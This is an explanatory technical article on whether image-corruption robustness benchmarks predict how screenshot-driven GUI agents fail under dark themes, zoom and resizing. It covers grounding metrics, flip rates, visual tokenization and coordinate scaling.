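# Does image-corruption robustness predict how screenshot agents fail?

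## The question and the two kinds of test

Screenshot agents are AI systems that operate software by looking at images of the screen and issuing clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. Suppose an agent adds an appointment to a web calendar in a light theme at 100% browser zoom, and every click lands where it should. The user then switches to the dark theme or sets the zoom to 70%. The calendar still has the same buttons with the same functions, and most people would carry on without trouble. But the agent receives a different image and may miss the "Save" button.

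Both changes have lowered scores in tests. In *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), GTA1-7B, a model that specializes in locating interface elements, found 92.8% of the elements named in the instructions when web pages were at normal size and 89.2% at 70% zoom. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agents on simple tasks in small applications with interchangeable themes. UI-TARS, which works from screenshots alone, completed fewer tasks in the dark theme, but the other six agents did not show this pattern.

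Computer vision has a longer record of testing models on altered images, with image classifiers and more recently larger models run on standard sets of blurred, noisy, recolored and rescaled pictures. Some of these alterations look much like changes on a screen. Color inversion resembles a dark theme, and lost resolution resembles zooming out. If the resemblance is close enough, developers could use the existing results to predict where a screenshot agent will fail. Whether they can depends on how the two kinds of test work and on what developers want to predict.

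### Screenshot agents and GUI grounding

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who build agents on Claude models, describes a typical cycle. The model receives the user's request and requests a screenshot. It then outputs an action, such as a left click at (512, 742), measured in screenshot pixels from the top left corner. The developer's program performs the click and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model requests no further action. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* calls click accuracy the foundation of any such system, because forms stay empty and workflows fail when clicks land in the wrong place.

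The model inside the agent is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes an image together with text and produces text, including the coordinates of clicks. Software may resize a screenshot before the network receives it as visual tokens, units that each cover a small square of pixels or a few adjoining squares. Some agents also read the accessibility tree, a text description of the interface elements that software exposes to assistive tools. The interface's colors can change without changing this tree. Ullrich and colleagues chose UI-TARS for a closer look at appearance because it does not read the tree.

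GUI (graphical user interface) grounding is the task of finding the place on a screenshot that an instruction refers to. Researchers usually draw a box around the target and count a predicted point as a hit if it falls inside. The hit rate is the share of test items with a hit. A click one pixel outside the box counts the same as a click on the far side of the screen. Wang and colleagues also measured how far predicted points were from the center of the box, but found no trends that the hit rate had not already shown.

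### How a corruption benchmark works

In this field a corruption is a change computed on the pixels of a finished image. The model for most later tests is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection for object recognition. They chose 15 corruptions in four families:

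- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. Most of the corruptions imitate effects of cameras and the physical world. Motion blur comes from a moving camera, frost from ice on the lens, and Gaussian noise from poor light. A screenshot isn't taken with a camera, so only a few of the corruptions, such as JPEG compression and pixelation, could affect it in the same form.

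The list includes both photometric and spatial changes. A photometric change alters brightness, contrast or color and leaves everything in its place. A spatial change moves, resizes or distorts what is in the image. Elastic distortion, for example, stretches or contracts small regions. Both kinds only make it harder for a classifier to name the object in a photograph. For a model that must return a point, a spatial change may also move the correct answer.

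Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure average performance under ordinary damage, whereas adversarial testing searches for the small alteration that does the most harm to one particular model. They asked researchers not to train networks on the ImageNet-C corruptions, so that a good score would indicate general robustness rather than familiarity with the test.

To sum up 75 results in one figure, they defined the corruption error. Let E(s,c) be the percentage of images that the model under test gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) the same percentage for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick. Then

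CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + A(2,c) + … + A(5,c)]

The division corrects for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others: fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. Take invented error rates for a single corruption:

| | Unchanged images | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum, severities 1–5 |
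|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 23% | 32% | 44% | 56% | 68% | 80% | 280 |
| AlexNet | 50% | 64% | 72% | 80% | 88% | 96% | 400 |

The corruption error is 280/400, or 70%. The model makes fewer errors than AlexNet at every severity, but it also makes fewer on unchanged images (23% against 50%). To account for such differences, Hendrycks and Dietterich added a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's error on unchanged images from every term before dividing. Here it is (280 − 5 × 23) / (400 − 5 × 50) = 165/150, or 110%. By this measure the model is slightly worse than AlexNet, because corruption increases its error more.

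In the paper's own results, ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network than AlexNet, misclassified 23.9% of the unchanged photographs, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and had an mCE of 76.7%. The relative measure barely improved between the two networks and may have got worse, so most of the apparent gain in robustness came from better accuracy on unchanged photographs.

Researchers have since applied the design to vision-language models. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) used 42 corruptions at three severities, plus seven changes that are either on or off, such as color inversion. They kept the formula for mCE but replaced AlexNet with whichever of their models had the lowest accuracy on unchanged images, so their mCE values are not comparable with those from ImageNet-C. They also questioned the idea of severity because they found that visibly stronger changes are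 often not more harmful.

### When the software draws the screen again

Corruption tests work on screenshots too. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (2025) applies a transformation T to a screenshot s and checks whether the model's prediction on the result, s' = T(s), still falls inside the original target box. The box needs no adjustment as long as the transformation doesn't move the target.

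A dark theme or a zoom level takes effect before the software draws the screen, and the agent sees only the result. Such a re-rendered change follows rules written by designers and browser makers, and there may be no single formula that reproduces it from the old pixels.

Zoom is the clearest case. *Understanding SC 1.4.10 Reflow (Level AA)*, an accessibility guide from the web standards body W3C, explains that when a user enlarges a page, the content grows and the viewport, the visible area measured in the page's own units, shrinks. A window that is 1,280 units wide at 100% zoom is only 320 units wide at 400%. Lines of text wrap at new points. In W3C's example of a news site at this narrow width, the stories stack into one column, the media player moves to the bottom of the viewport, and the main navigation is hidden behind a menu button. Zooming out has the opposite effect. At 70%, the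 same window is about 1,830 units wide, and a page may use the extra space to show columns and links that it had hidden.

Changing the theme may replace parts of the image. Apple's *Supporting Dark Mode in your interface* explains that developers can set separate color values for light and dark appearances, as well as high-contrast versions. According to Apple's *Providing images for different appearances*, they can also supply different image files, and the system can choose among them based on light, dark and high-contrast settings and screen resolution. Apple's design guidelines recommend separate icons where one drawing does not suit both themes. For example, an icon of a full moon might need a subtle dark outline. Color inversion, which replaces each color value v with 255 minus v, would not add that outline.

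A test of re-rendered changes therefore needs access to the software, not only a picture of it. Wang and colleagues loaded saved web pages in a browser, applied a change to each, located the target element again, recorded its new bounding box and then took the screenshot. They did this for 390 test items in four versions: the original page, the page at 70% zoom, the page with smaller text, and the page with a different style. Reviewers checked the items by hand and discarded any that had a misplaced box or an ambiguous instruction in any version. ImageNet-C has no counterpart to this check, since a photograph of a toucan keeps its label under any amount of fog. Redrawing a page can make the label wrong. For example, if a link has moved into a closed menu, the correct first click is now on the menu button.

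The tradeoff is that interface tests control single factors less well. The style version in Wang and colleagues' test applies a new stylesheet and also reorders the elements, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a dark theme from the effect of moving elements. Interface tests also lack a common scale of severity. The researchers tested one zoom level, and there is no standard for judging whether 70% zoom corresponds to a mild blur or a strong one.

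Other tests let the agent act on the live interface and judge the finished task. In Ullrich and colleagues' test environment, the agent succeeds only if the application reaches exactly the intended state, for example a to-do list with the new item and no other change. The changes in *RealGUINoise* (2026), an interactive benchmark, include smaller and low-contrast text set in the web page itself. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, kept the design of mobile applications fixed and filled them with content to suit different users, so the agent received the same request with different content on the screen. This also redraws the interface, but in a way that image corruption hardly imitates.

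### Three meanings of "predict"

To say that corruption tests predict the failures of screenshot agents can mean three different things:

1. Changes: the tests show which kinds of change will do harm.
2. Models: the tests show which models will withstand interface changes and which will not.
3. Training methods: what makes a model more robust to corruptions also makes an agent more robust to interface changes.

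Each needs its own evidence. For changes, one would rank corruptions by how much they lower performance, rank the interface changes that resemble them in the same way, and compare the two rankings. A developer with a reliable ranking would know whether to test zoom levels before themes. But a ranking averaged over many models may be wrong for the one in use, as the dark-theme result for UI-TARS suggests.

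Model rankings from the two kinds of test can be compared only if the same models go through both. If the rankings matched, a buyer could choose an agent by its corruption scores. But they could also match simply because a model that is better at everything tends to do better on both tests, as the AlexNet example suggests. Researchers therefore look for effective robustness, which is accuracy on changed images beyond what accuracy on unchanged images would predict.

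Training methods are the hardest case because the claim is causal. Two scores may rise together across models because larger models with more varied data do well on both. That would not show that training on blurred images, for example, helps an agent cope with a rearranged page. Even within photographs, the benefits can be narrow. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a network on one type of blur did not enable it to handle other blurs.

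Answering yes to one question does not settle the others. Suppose every model loses exactly five points from lost resolution and five from zooming out. Corruption tests would then perfectly predict the loss from zooming out, but they would be useless for choosing between models.

### Measuring a change in performance

The simplest measure is the drop in percentage points, which is accuracy on unchanged images minus accuracy on changed ones. The relative drop divides this difference by the accuracy on unchanged images. The two measures can rank models differently. Wang and colleagues also gave instructions that identify a target by its neighbor, such as "the button above 'Email'". At 70% zoom, GTA1's accuracy on these instructions fell 7.9 points from 65.8%, and UI-TARS-1.5's fell 5.4 points from 35.0%. GTA1 had the larger drop in points, but UI-TARS-1.5 had the larger relative drop, at about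 15% compared with about 12%.

How far a score can fall without usable images also depends on the test. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images from two sets of multiple-choice questions, models lost 46.7 points on average on one set but only 11.9 on the other, where much of the score came from general knowledge or guessing. A five-point drop is therefore a larger share of the loss from removing the images on the second set. In GUI grounding, a model has little to fall back on without the image, which is another reason not to expect drops of the same size there as in question answering.

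Both kinds of drop compare totals, and totals can conceal a good deal. Take ten invented items, each a button to click, first in a light theme and then in a dark one:

| Items | Light theme | Dark theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | hit | hit |
| 5–7 | hit | miss |
| 8–10 | miss | hit |
| Accuracy | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Accuracy is 70% in both themes, so the drop is zero, but six of the ten outcomes have changed. The flip rate, the share of items whose outcome changes in either direction, is 60%. It can't be higher if accuracy stays at 70%, because each new failure must be offset by a new success on one of the three items the agent originally missed. If accuracy stays at 90%, the flip rate can be at most 20%. A user who relies on the agent to press button 5 can't tell from the unchanged average whether it still will.

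Other papers use the term differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich's "Flip Rate" counts changes of answer between successive frames of a slowly changing image and divides the result by AlexNet's. Saxena and colleagues count only changes from correct to incorrect.

Whether a drop is larger than chance would produce is a question for McNemar's test, which suits data where the same items appear under both conditions. It sets aside every item whose outcome stayed the same. Of the rest, b items went from correct to incorrect and c from incorrect to correct. If the change had no systematic effect, the two numbers should be about equal. With a small correction for working in whole numbers, the test statistic is

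(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. Imagine 390 items of which 60 flip. With b = 40 and c = 20 the statistic is 19²/60, about 6.0, and the harm is significant. With b = 32 and c = 28 it is 3²/60, or 0.15, and there is no sign of a systematic effect, although the flip rate is 15.4% both times. When few items flip, an exact calculation replaces the formula; Wang and colleagues switch to it below 25 flips. In the ten-item example b and c are both 3, so the test finds nothing. Had all six flips been failures, the exact probability would have been 2 × (1/2)⁶, about 3%, and five failures with no gains would not have been enough.

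Wang and colleagues' results show why both measures are necessary, because 70% zoom and the style change flipped about equally many outcomes but zoom did far more net harm. Across three models and several ways of prompting them, zoom flipped 15.5% of outcomes and the style change flipped 14.9%. Zoom turned 485 hits into misses and 241 misses into hits, and its effect was significant in 9 of 12 comparisons. The style change turned 378 hits into misses and 320 misses into hits, a net loss of just over one percentage point, and its effect was significant in only 1 of 12 comparisons. The pooled style counts would just pass the 5% threshold, but the test assumes independent items, and these counts include the same 390 items twelve times. The style change may therefore have caused a small real loss, but the data don't establish one.

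A flip rate also needs a baseline, because many models are partly random and can answer the same screenshot differently on a second run. Ullrich and colleagues repeated tasks within a single version of their applications and compared the spread of results with the spread across versions. For UI-TARS and two other models, the spread across versions was more than twice as large, so random variation alone does not explain the differences between versions. Park and colleagues use a stricter measure of consistency, the share of task types that an agent completes for every user. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 48.5% of all tasks in their test, but only 22.5% of task types for every user.

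## How a screenshot becomes a click

A miss in a GUI grounding test does not reveal where the error arose. The model may have misread a label. It may also have found the right button and written a slightly wrong coordinate, or the developer's program may have sent a correct coordinate to the wrong part of the screen. Along this path a visual change can do four kinds of damage:

- Legibility: the model can no longer read a piece of text.
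- Recognition: it can no longer tell what an element is, for example that three short lines stand for a menu.
- State: it can no longer tell whether an element is selected, open or disabled.
- Location: the click lands in the wrong place.

The hit rate measures whether a click lands in the right place, so it reflects lost legibility or recognition only when they lead to a wrong point, and it usually doesn't capture errors about state. In an example task from OpenAI, the agent has to click "Show filters" only if the filter panel is closed. An agent that mistakes an open panel for a closed one will click the button when it shouldn't, and that click can still count as a hit.

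### From the drawn screen to the resized image

The operating system and the application first draw the screen with the chosen theme, text size and browser zoom. They also apply display scaling, which uses more pixels for each element on dense displays, so a button 24 units wide may take up 48 pixels on a Mac with a Retina display. Any of the four kinds of damage can begin at this step. A theme can make text too pale to read, replace a familiar icon or change the color that marks a selected item, and zoom can move a button.

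Then a program takes the screenshot, which may not include everything a person would see. Anthropic gives the example of dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside the captured browser area. The model appears to fail the task, but the menu is missing from its image. Saving the screenshot as a JPEG rather than a PNG, which preserves every pixel, also discards fine detail to reduce the file size. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to image input, warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read.

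Next, the screenshot has to fit the model's pixel limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives two limits for Claude. Neither side may be too long, and the image may not contain too many blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. The number of blocks is

⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Claude models from version 4.7 onward accept up to 2,576 pixels per side and 4,784 blocks, and older ones accept 1,568 of each. For most screenshots the number of blocks is the tighter limit. A screenshot of a 4K display, which has 3840 by 2160 pixels, has to shrink to 2576 by 1449 for the newer models and to 1456 by 819 for the older ones.

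OpenAI's limits are looser. Its *Computer use* recommends a setting called "original" for screenshots, which keeps up to 10.24 million pixels and improves click accuracy. A 4K screenshot has 8.3 million pixels, so it is not shrunk. The *Image input token and cost calculator* advises developers to choose "high", a setting that uses fewer pixels, only when a task does not depend on full resolution or precise coordinates.

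Developers may also shrink screenshots more than they have to, because smaller images cost less. Anthropic recommends 1280 by 720 as one of two sizes for general desktop tasks and advises against anything below 960 by 540. When a 4K screenshot is reduced to 1280 by 720, an icon of 24 by 24 pixels becomes 8 by 8. Shrinking mainly harms legibility and recognition, but it can also hide a state, for example by erasing the tick in a small checkbox. In Anthropic's internal tests, mostly with the Claude 4.6 family, common resizing algorithms all produced the same results. If that holds for other models, a corruption test can imitate this step without copying the exact algorithm.

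### From pixels to visual tokens

The first part of a vision-language model, the vision encoder, cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, two models from Alibaba with openly available weights, are well-documented examples. Qwen2.5-VL uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels and joins each group of two by two into one visual token, so a token covers 28 by 28 pixels. In Qwen3-VL the patches are 16 pixels wide and the tokens 32. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of tokens for an image of height H and width W:

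- Qwen2.5-VL: H × W / (14 × 14 × 4)
- Qwen3-VL: H × W / (16 × 16 × 4)

So an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in the older model and 784 in the newer one. The blocks in Anthropic's limit are also visual tokens. OpenAI's patches are 32 pixels wide, according to its *image cost calculator*.

Larger screenshots produce more tokens in these models. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) traces this design to Qwen2-VL. The original Qwen-VL instead resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels and compressed the result into 256 units, as *Training a Vision Language Model as Smartphone Assistant* (2024) describes. A 24-pixel icon on a 4K screen would have shrunk to less than 3 pixels wide and 5 high. Findings about low resolution in models of that generation may therefore not apply to current ones.

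The 8-pixel icon in the 1280 by 720 image covers 64 of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 token, or about 8%. The rest of the token shows the background and perhaps part of a neighboring element. The model can still pick up the icon, but the token also changes whenever the surroundings change. The icon fits inside a single token only if it starts at one of the first 21 of 28 pixel positions, both horizontally and vertically. For an icon placed at random, the chance of this is (21/28)², or about 56%. Otherwise the grid splits it between two or four tokens. A layout change that shifts the icon by a few pixels can therefore give the model quite different tokens, even though a person would hardly notice.

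Each token also comes with a position. *AQuaUI* (2026), a method that drops some of a GUI agent's visual tokens, has to pass the original positions of the remaining tokens to Qwen3-VL. Otherwise the model would treat them as if they were packed closely together, which would corrupt the geometry it needs for grounding. A photometric change alters the tokens' content but not their positions, while a spatial change puts different content at a given position.

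The meaning of an element can depend on distant parts of the screen, such as the heading of a long table column. In most layers of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, each patch interacts only with others in the same window of at most 112 by 112 pixels. Only four layers connect patches across the whole image, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The language model has to make the remaining connections as it processes the visual tokens together with the instruction. For click tasks, Anthropic recommends placing the instruction before the screenshot because this improves accuracy, although its general advice is to put images first.

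### From coordinates to the click

A Qwen model writes a three-digit coordinate as three separate digits, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *BAMI* is a source of error. Training rewards the model for correct digits, but a click's accuracy depends on its distance from the target. If the correct value is 789, an answer of 189 has one wrong digit but is 600 pixels off, while 801 has three wrong digits but is only 12 pixels off. So when a visual change makes the model less certain, its click may miss the target by a large distance or a small one.

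Zhang and colleagues also examined 50 errors that the grounding model TianXi-Action-7B made on ScreenSpot-Pro, a difficult set of screenshots from professional software. To find the cause of each error, they covered random parts of the screenshot 300 times and mapped where the model's answers fell. They attributed 27 errors to confusion with similar or misleading elements, 10 to an offset from the right element and 7 to a failure to recognize the target. The other six fitted none of these groups. The sample is small and comes from one model on unaltered screenshots, so the proportions may differ after a change of theme or zoom. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 57.8% when the researchers had the model look again at a cropped area and used a second model to choose among several candidates, which offers some support for their diagnosis.

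Claude gives coordinates in screenshot pixels, so the developer's program then multiplies them by the ratio of screen size to screenshot size to get screen positions. For a 4K screen and a 1280 by 720 screenshot, the ratio is 3. An icon at (400, 200) in the screenshot is at (1200, 600) on the screen, and an error of one pixel in the screenshot becomes three on the screen. The center of the 8-pixel icon is only 4 pixels from its edge.

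Qwen3-VL can also answer on a fixed grid from 0 to 999, whatever the size of the image. The media-editing benchmark *CutVerse* (2026) converts the horizontal value with

x on screen = ⌊x × screen width / 999⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. On a 4K screen, 500 becomes pixel 1921 and 501 becomes pixel 1925. *CutVerse* allows images of up to 13.1 million pixels, so the model receives a 4K screenshot at almost exactly its original size (the program rounds each side to a multiple of 32). Even so, an error of one grid step moves the click by about four pixels horizontally. The table follows the same icon through four configurations.

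| Image the model receives | Width of the icon | Share of one token's area | Effect of a one-step error on the 4K screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 × 720, tokens of 28 px | 8 px | 8% | 3 px |
| 1456 × 819, tokens of 28 px (limit for older Claude models) | 9.1 px | 11% | 2.6 px |
| 2576 × 1449, tokens of 28 px (limit for newer Claude models) | 16.1 px | 33% | 1.5 px |
| About 3840 × 2160, tokens of 32 px (Qwen3-VL with the 0–999 grid) | 24 px | 56% | 3.8 px across, 2.2 px down |

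Claude's computer use tool partly remedies this with a zoom action that returns one region of the screen at full resolution. The icon is then 24 pixels wide again and easier to recognize. But Claude still gives the click in the coordinates of the downscaled full screenshot, so an error of one pixel there moves the click three pixels on the screen.

Some misses come from the program that scales the model's coordinates to the screen, not from the model itself. If the program doesn't multiply by 3, a click meant for (1200, 600) lands at (400, 200). Smaller scaling errors can also cause a miss. Claude's image processing pads each screenshot at the right and bottom edges until both sides are multiples of 28, which turns 1280 by 720 into 1288 by 728. A program that divides by the padded height instead of the original height places clicks near the bottom of a 4K screen about 24 pixels too high,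 the full height of the icon. Anthropic recommends checking the scaling first when clicks are consistently off in one direction. Near misses are more likely to come from tiny targets, lost detail or a distorted aspect ratio.

Display scaling can cause the same kind of failure. Screenshots are measured in physical pixels, but mouse commands often use the operating system's larger units, and on a Retina display the two differ by a factor of 2. An agent that was built on an ordinary monitor and doesn't adjust for this difference will misclick on a Retina display, even when the model's coordinates are correct. A corruption test of the model can't detect this error because it arises after the model has answered.

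### How screenshots differ from photographs

Screenshots are cleaner than photographs. They contain no camera noise, and two screenshots of the same unchanged screen are normally identical pixel for pixel. Large areas have a single flat color, and the same letter in the same font looks much the same everywhere. A model that handles a slightly grainy photograph may still have trouble with a grainy screenshot, because real screenshots rarely contain grain for it to learn from.

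Screenshots also lose more useful detail than photographs when they are shrunk. A toucan's large beak is still easy to see in a photograph at a third of its original size, but letters consist of thin strokes, often only one or two pixels wide at ordinary display settings. If an image of a black line one pixel wide on a white page is shrunk to a third by averaging, the new pixel combines one black value with two white ones, (0 + 255 + 255) / 3 = 170, which is light gray. The line's difference from the white background falls from 255 to 85. If the page has such a line at every third pixel, the result is an even gray surface with no lines.

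Targets are also tiny. The 24-pixel icon covers about 0.007% of a 4K screen and may fill only part of one Qwen2.5-VL token. An object that fills half of a 448-by-448-pixel photograph covers about 128 tokens, so if damage affects some of them, others still show what the object is.

Many elements also look alike. A list of files may have the same trash icon in every row, distinguished only by its position and the file name next to it. An image classifier can mistake one toucan for another and still give the correct answer, but an agent that picks the wrong trash icon deletes the wrong file. Most of the errors Zhang and colleagues examined involved confusions of this general kind.

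Tests of grounding in photographs close only part of this gap. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) includes results on RefCOCO, in which the model must find a person or object in a photograph from a description. A model that scores well on RefCOCO may still fail to find a small icon among twenty similar ones. But vision-language models get much more training with text than classic image classifiers do. Even the original Qwen-VL's training included reading text in images and locating objects, and *Training a Vision Language Model as Smartphone Assistant* suggests that both help with screens.

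### Which corruptions have a counterpart on the screen

The table below pairs common corruptions with the most similar change a screenshot agent might encounter. The pairings are based on how each change arises and what it does to the image, not on measurements. It remains to be tested whether models respond in the same way to closely matched changes.

| Corruption | Nearest counterpart | Main difference |
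|---|---|---|
| Downsampling, pixelation | Resizing the screenshot to the pixel limit | Almost none for downsampling; browser zoom also rearranges the page |
| JPEG compression | Screenshots saved as JPEG; remote desktops that compress the picture | Remote desktops may use other methods, and quality can vary across the screen |
| Defocus or Gaussian blur | A low-resolution picture enlarged to fit a window | The blur often affects one window or image and leaves the rest sharp |
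| Color inversion | The accessibility setting that inverts colors | Some systems may invert the display but not the screenshot; dark themes choose each color separately |
| Lower contrast | Pale text, grayed-out controls | Gray often means that a control is disabled |
| Changed brightness | A page that darkens behind a dialog | The dark part is usually unavailable until the dialog closes |
| Color jitter | A different accent color or theme | The software recolors some elements and leaves others |
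| Stretching | A screenshot forced into a different aspect ratio | Almost none |
| Elastic distortion, frosted glass blur | No close counterpart | |
| Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | None | A screenshot does not pass through a camera sensor |
| Motion blur, zoom blur | None | A screenshot taken during an animation shows elements in between two positions, usually without streaks |
| Snow, frost, fog | None | |
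| Rotation, perspective | None | When a user turns a phone, the software draws a new upright layout |

In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, Zhao, Chen and Wang similarly left out lighting changes, perspective and random rotation because cameras and physical distortions do not affect interfaces. But they kept Gaussian noise, which has no obvious source on a screen either.

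By the count in the table, only 5 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C have a reasonably close counterpart: defocus blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. A screenshot agent will hardly ever meet the other ten, so developers should look at results for individual corruptions rather than the average (mCE). Resizing deserves the most attention, because a corruption test and an agent's own program can run the same operation. The match is weaker for contrast and brightness, which often indicate an element's state on a screen. The agent may therefore be right to leave the element alone, while a classifier should give the same answer at any brightness.

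The table omits many interface changes because no standard corruption resembles them. Examples include rearranged pages, a dialog that covers a button, and a software update that replaces a word with an icon.

### How the accessibility tree bypasses the image

An agent can sometimes find a button without pixels by reading the accessibility tree, which lists elements with their roles and labels, and often with states such as "checked" or "disabled". The agent can then refer to an element by name or number, and the software locates and clicks it.

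In a sample program from OpenAI, the model operates a form for visitor badges without handling coordinates. It receives the text of the page and a short list of elements, including a button labeled "Create badge" with the reference "save". The model outputs a request to click "save", and the developer's program finds the button and clicks it. The sample program writes the list itself, but an accessibility tree supplies the same kind of information. Anthropic offers a similar browser tool, which reads and operates the page directly, and considers it the better choice for tasks that stay within web pages.

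Resizing and compressing the screenshot leave such a list unchanged, as does a new color scheme. The agent can still read every label, and the click goes to the right element at any screen resolution. But a layout change can alter the list. If a narrow window moves a link into a closed menu, the link may disappear from the tree as well as from the screen.

Zhang and colleagues point out that structures like this tree are often missing or don't match what is on the screen. An icon without a label may appear only as "button", and a drawing program may show a whole canvas of shapes as a single element. The agent can then get the missing details only from the image.

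When an agent uses both the image and the tree, its failures are harder to predict from the image alone. It may misread a faint chart and choose the wrong button, but still click that button accurately. Access to the tree may also help explain why the dark theme hurt only UI-TARS in Ullrich and colleagues' test, although the agents differed in other ways too.

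## What corruption tests show about vision-language models

In most corruption tests, a model looks at a picture and answers a question about it. This shows whether the model can still read and recognize what is there, but doesn't require it to point to anything. A poor result suggests that the model would also struggle as a screenshot agent, but a model that does well could still click in the wrong place.

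### Early findings with image classifiers

The oldest findings come from convolutional networks, an earlier kind of image classifier that sorts pictures into fixed categories. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on ordinary images and tested them on negatives (color-inverted images), in which each pixel value x between 0 and 1 becomes 1 − x.

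| Images | Who classified them | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Network | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | Network | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| Traffic signs | Network | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| Traffic signs | Ten people | 98.5% | 97.3% |

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the differences between the networks to variety in the training images. Photographs show birds and cars in many colors, so a network learns to give color less weight. A given traffic sign always has the same colors, and the network trained on signs scored little better on negatives than the roughly 4% expected from random guessing. Interface icons are like traffic signs in this respect, unless the training data includes them in both light and dark themes.

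Making the training images more varied didn't help when the variety was of the wrong kind. Adding shifted and mirrored digits to the training set left accuracy on ordinary digits at 99% but lowered accuracy on negatives from 34.7% to 12.4%.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three standard networks on twelve kinds of distortion. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as dog or chair. People and networks did about equally well when the pictures lost their color. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with blur, noise and rotation. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind but did very badly on others. One network trained on pictures with scattered black and white pixels performed at chance level on another kind of noise,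 although the two kinds look much alike to people.

Losing color did little harm to these early networks, but reversing light and dark did a great deal. Vision-language models train on far more images, and *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of their basic visual abilities, describes them as "fairly robust to many common corruptions". It presumes, but has not tested, that this is because large training sets already contain many of these effects.

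### Which changes do the most harm

VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues, is the broadest test of these models, with 133 altered versions of each image. Its main comparison covers nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the question text stayed intact.

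The questions came from two existing sets. MMBench tests general perception and reasoning, and the models answered 85% to 91% of its questions correctly with unaltered images. MMMU-Pro has harder questions from 30 academic subjects, with ten answer options each, and the models scored 31% to 42%. To save computing time, Saxena and colleagues used samples of 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. One percentage point on MMBench is about nine questions, so differences of a fraction of a point mean little.

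| Change | Strength | Points lost on MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement ("upsample") | strongest, factor 6 | 26.3 to 33.9, depending on the model |
| Elastic distortion | strongest | 23.2 to 28.8, depending on the model |
| Vertical flip | on or off | 10.3 |
| Color inversion | on or off | 10.1 |
| Glass blur | weakest | 8.1 |
| Shrinking ("downsample") | strongest, factor 0.15 | 4.9 to 9.7, depending on the model family |
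| Solarization | weakest | 5.6 |
| Grayscale | on or off | 3.2 |
| Darkening | strongest, to a tenth of the brightness | 1.6 |
| JPEG compression | strongest, quality 20 | 0.3 for Qwen3-VL, 0.6 for InternVL3.5 |

The average loss of 1.6 points from darkening across all nine models is uncertain. A table in the paper's appendix gives the three Qwen models an average loss of 4.0 points from the strongest darkening, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. But even a 4-point loss would be only half the loss from the weakest glass blur.

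At the lowest strength, most corruptions had almost no effect: 304 of 378 combinations of model and corruption lowered the score by at most one point. At the highest strength, only 94 did, and 38 lowered it by more than ten. Strength still predicted the loss poorly. For 30% of the combinations on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, the loss shrank at least once as the corruption grew stronger.

Glass blur is the oddest case because it hurts most at its weakest setting. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the lowest strength, 5.6 at the middle and 4.1 at the highest. This corruption usually moves pixels a short distance at random and then blurs the result. The appendix lists only the strength of the blur, so the random movement may be the same at all three levels. If so, a stronger blur would smooth away more of the ragged edges, and the weakest setting would leave the most. Saxena and colleagues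 did not test this.

The loss from upsampling also needs care. Enlarging an image removes nothing from it, so a loss of 30 points is surprising, especially since shrinking to 15% of the width and height, which keeps only about 2% of the pixels, costs far less. The appendix gives the scale factors (1.5, 3 and 6) and the word "interpolation", but not what happens to the enlarged image next. There are at least three possibilities:

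- The image returns to its old size. It should then look almost the same as before, and the loss would be very hard to explain.
- The image stays large. The model then receives 36 times as many pixels at the highest factor, or its own software shrinks the image again.
- The image is cut to its old size. At factor 6, only 1/36 of the picture would remain, and a large loss would be no surprise.

The largest loss in the benchmark is weak evidence about screenshots until someone checks the program code. The results for shrinking are more relevant, because programs routinely shrink screenshots to fit a model's pixel limit.

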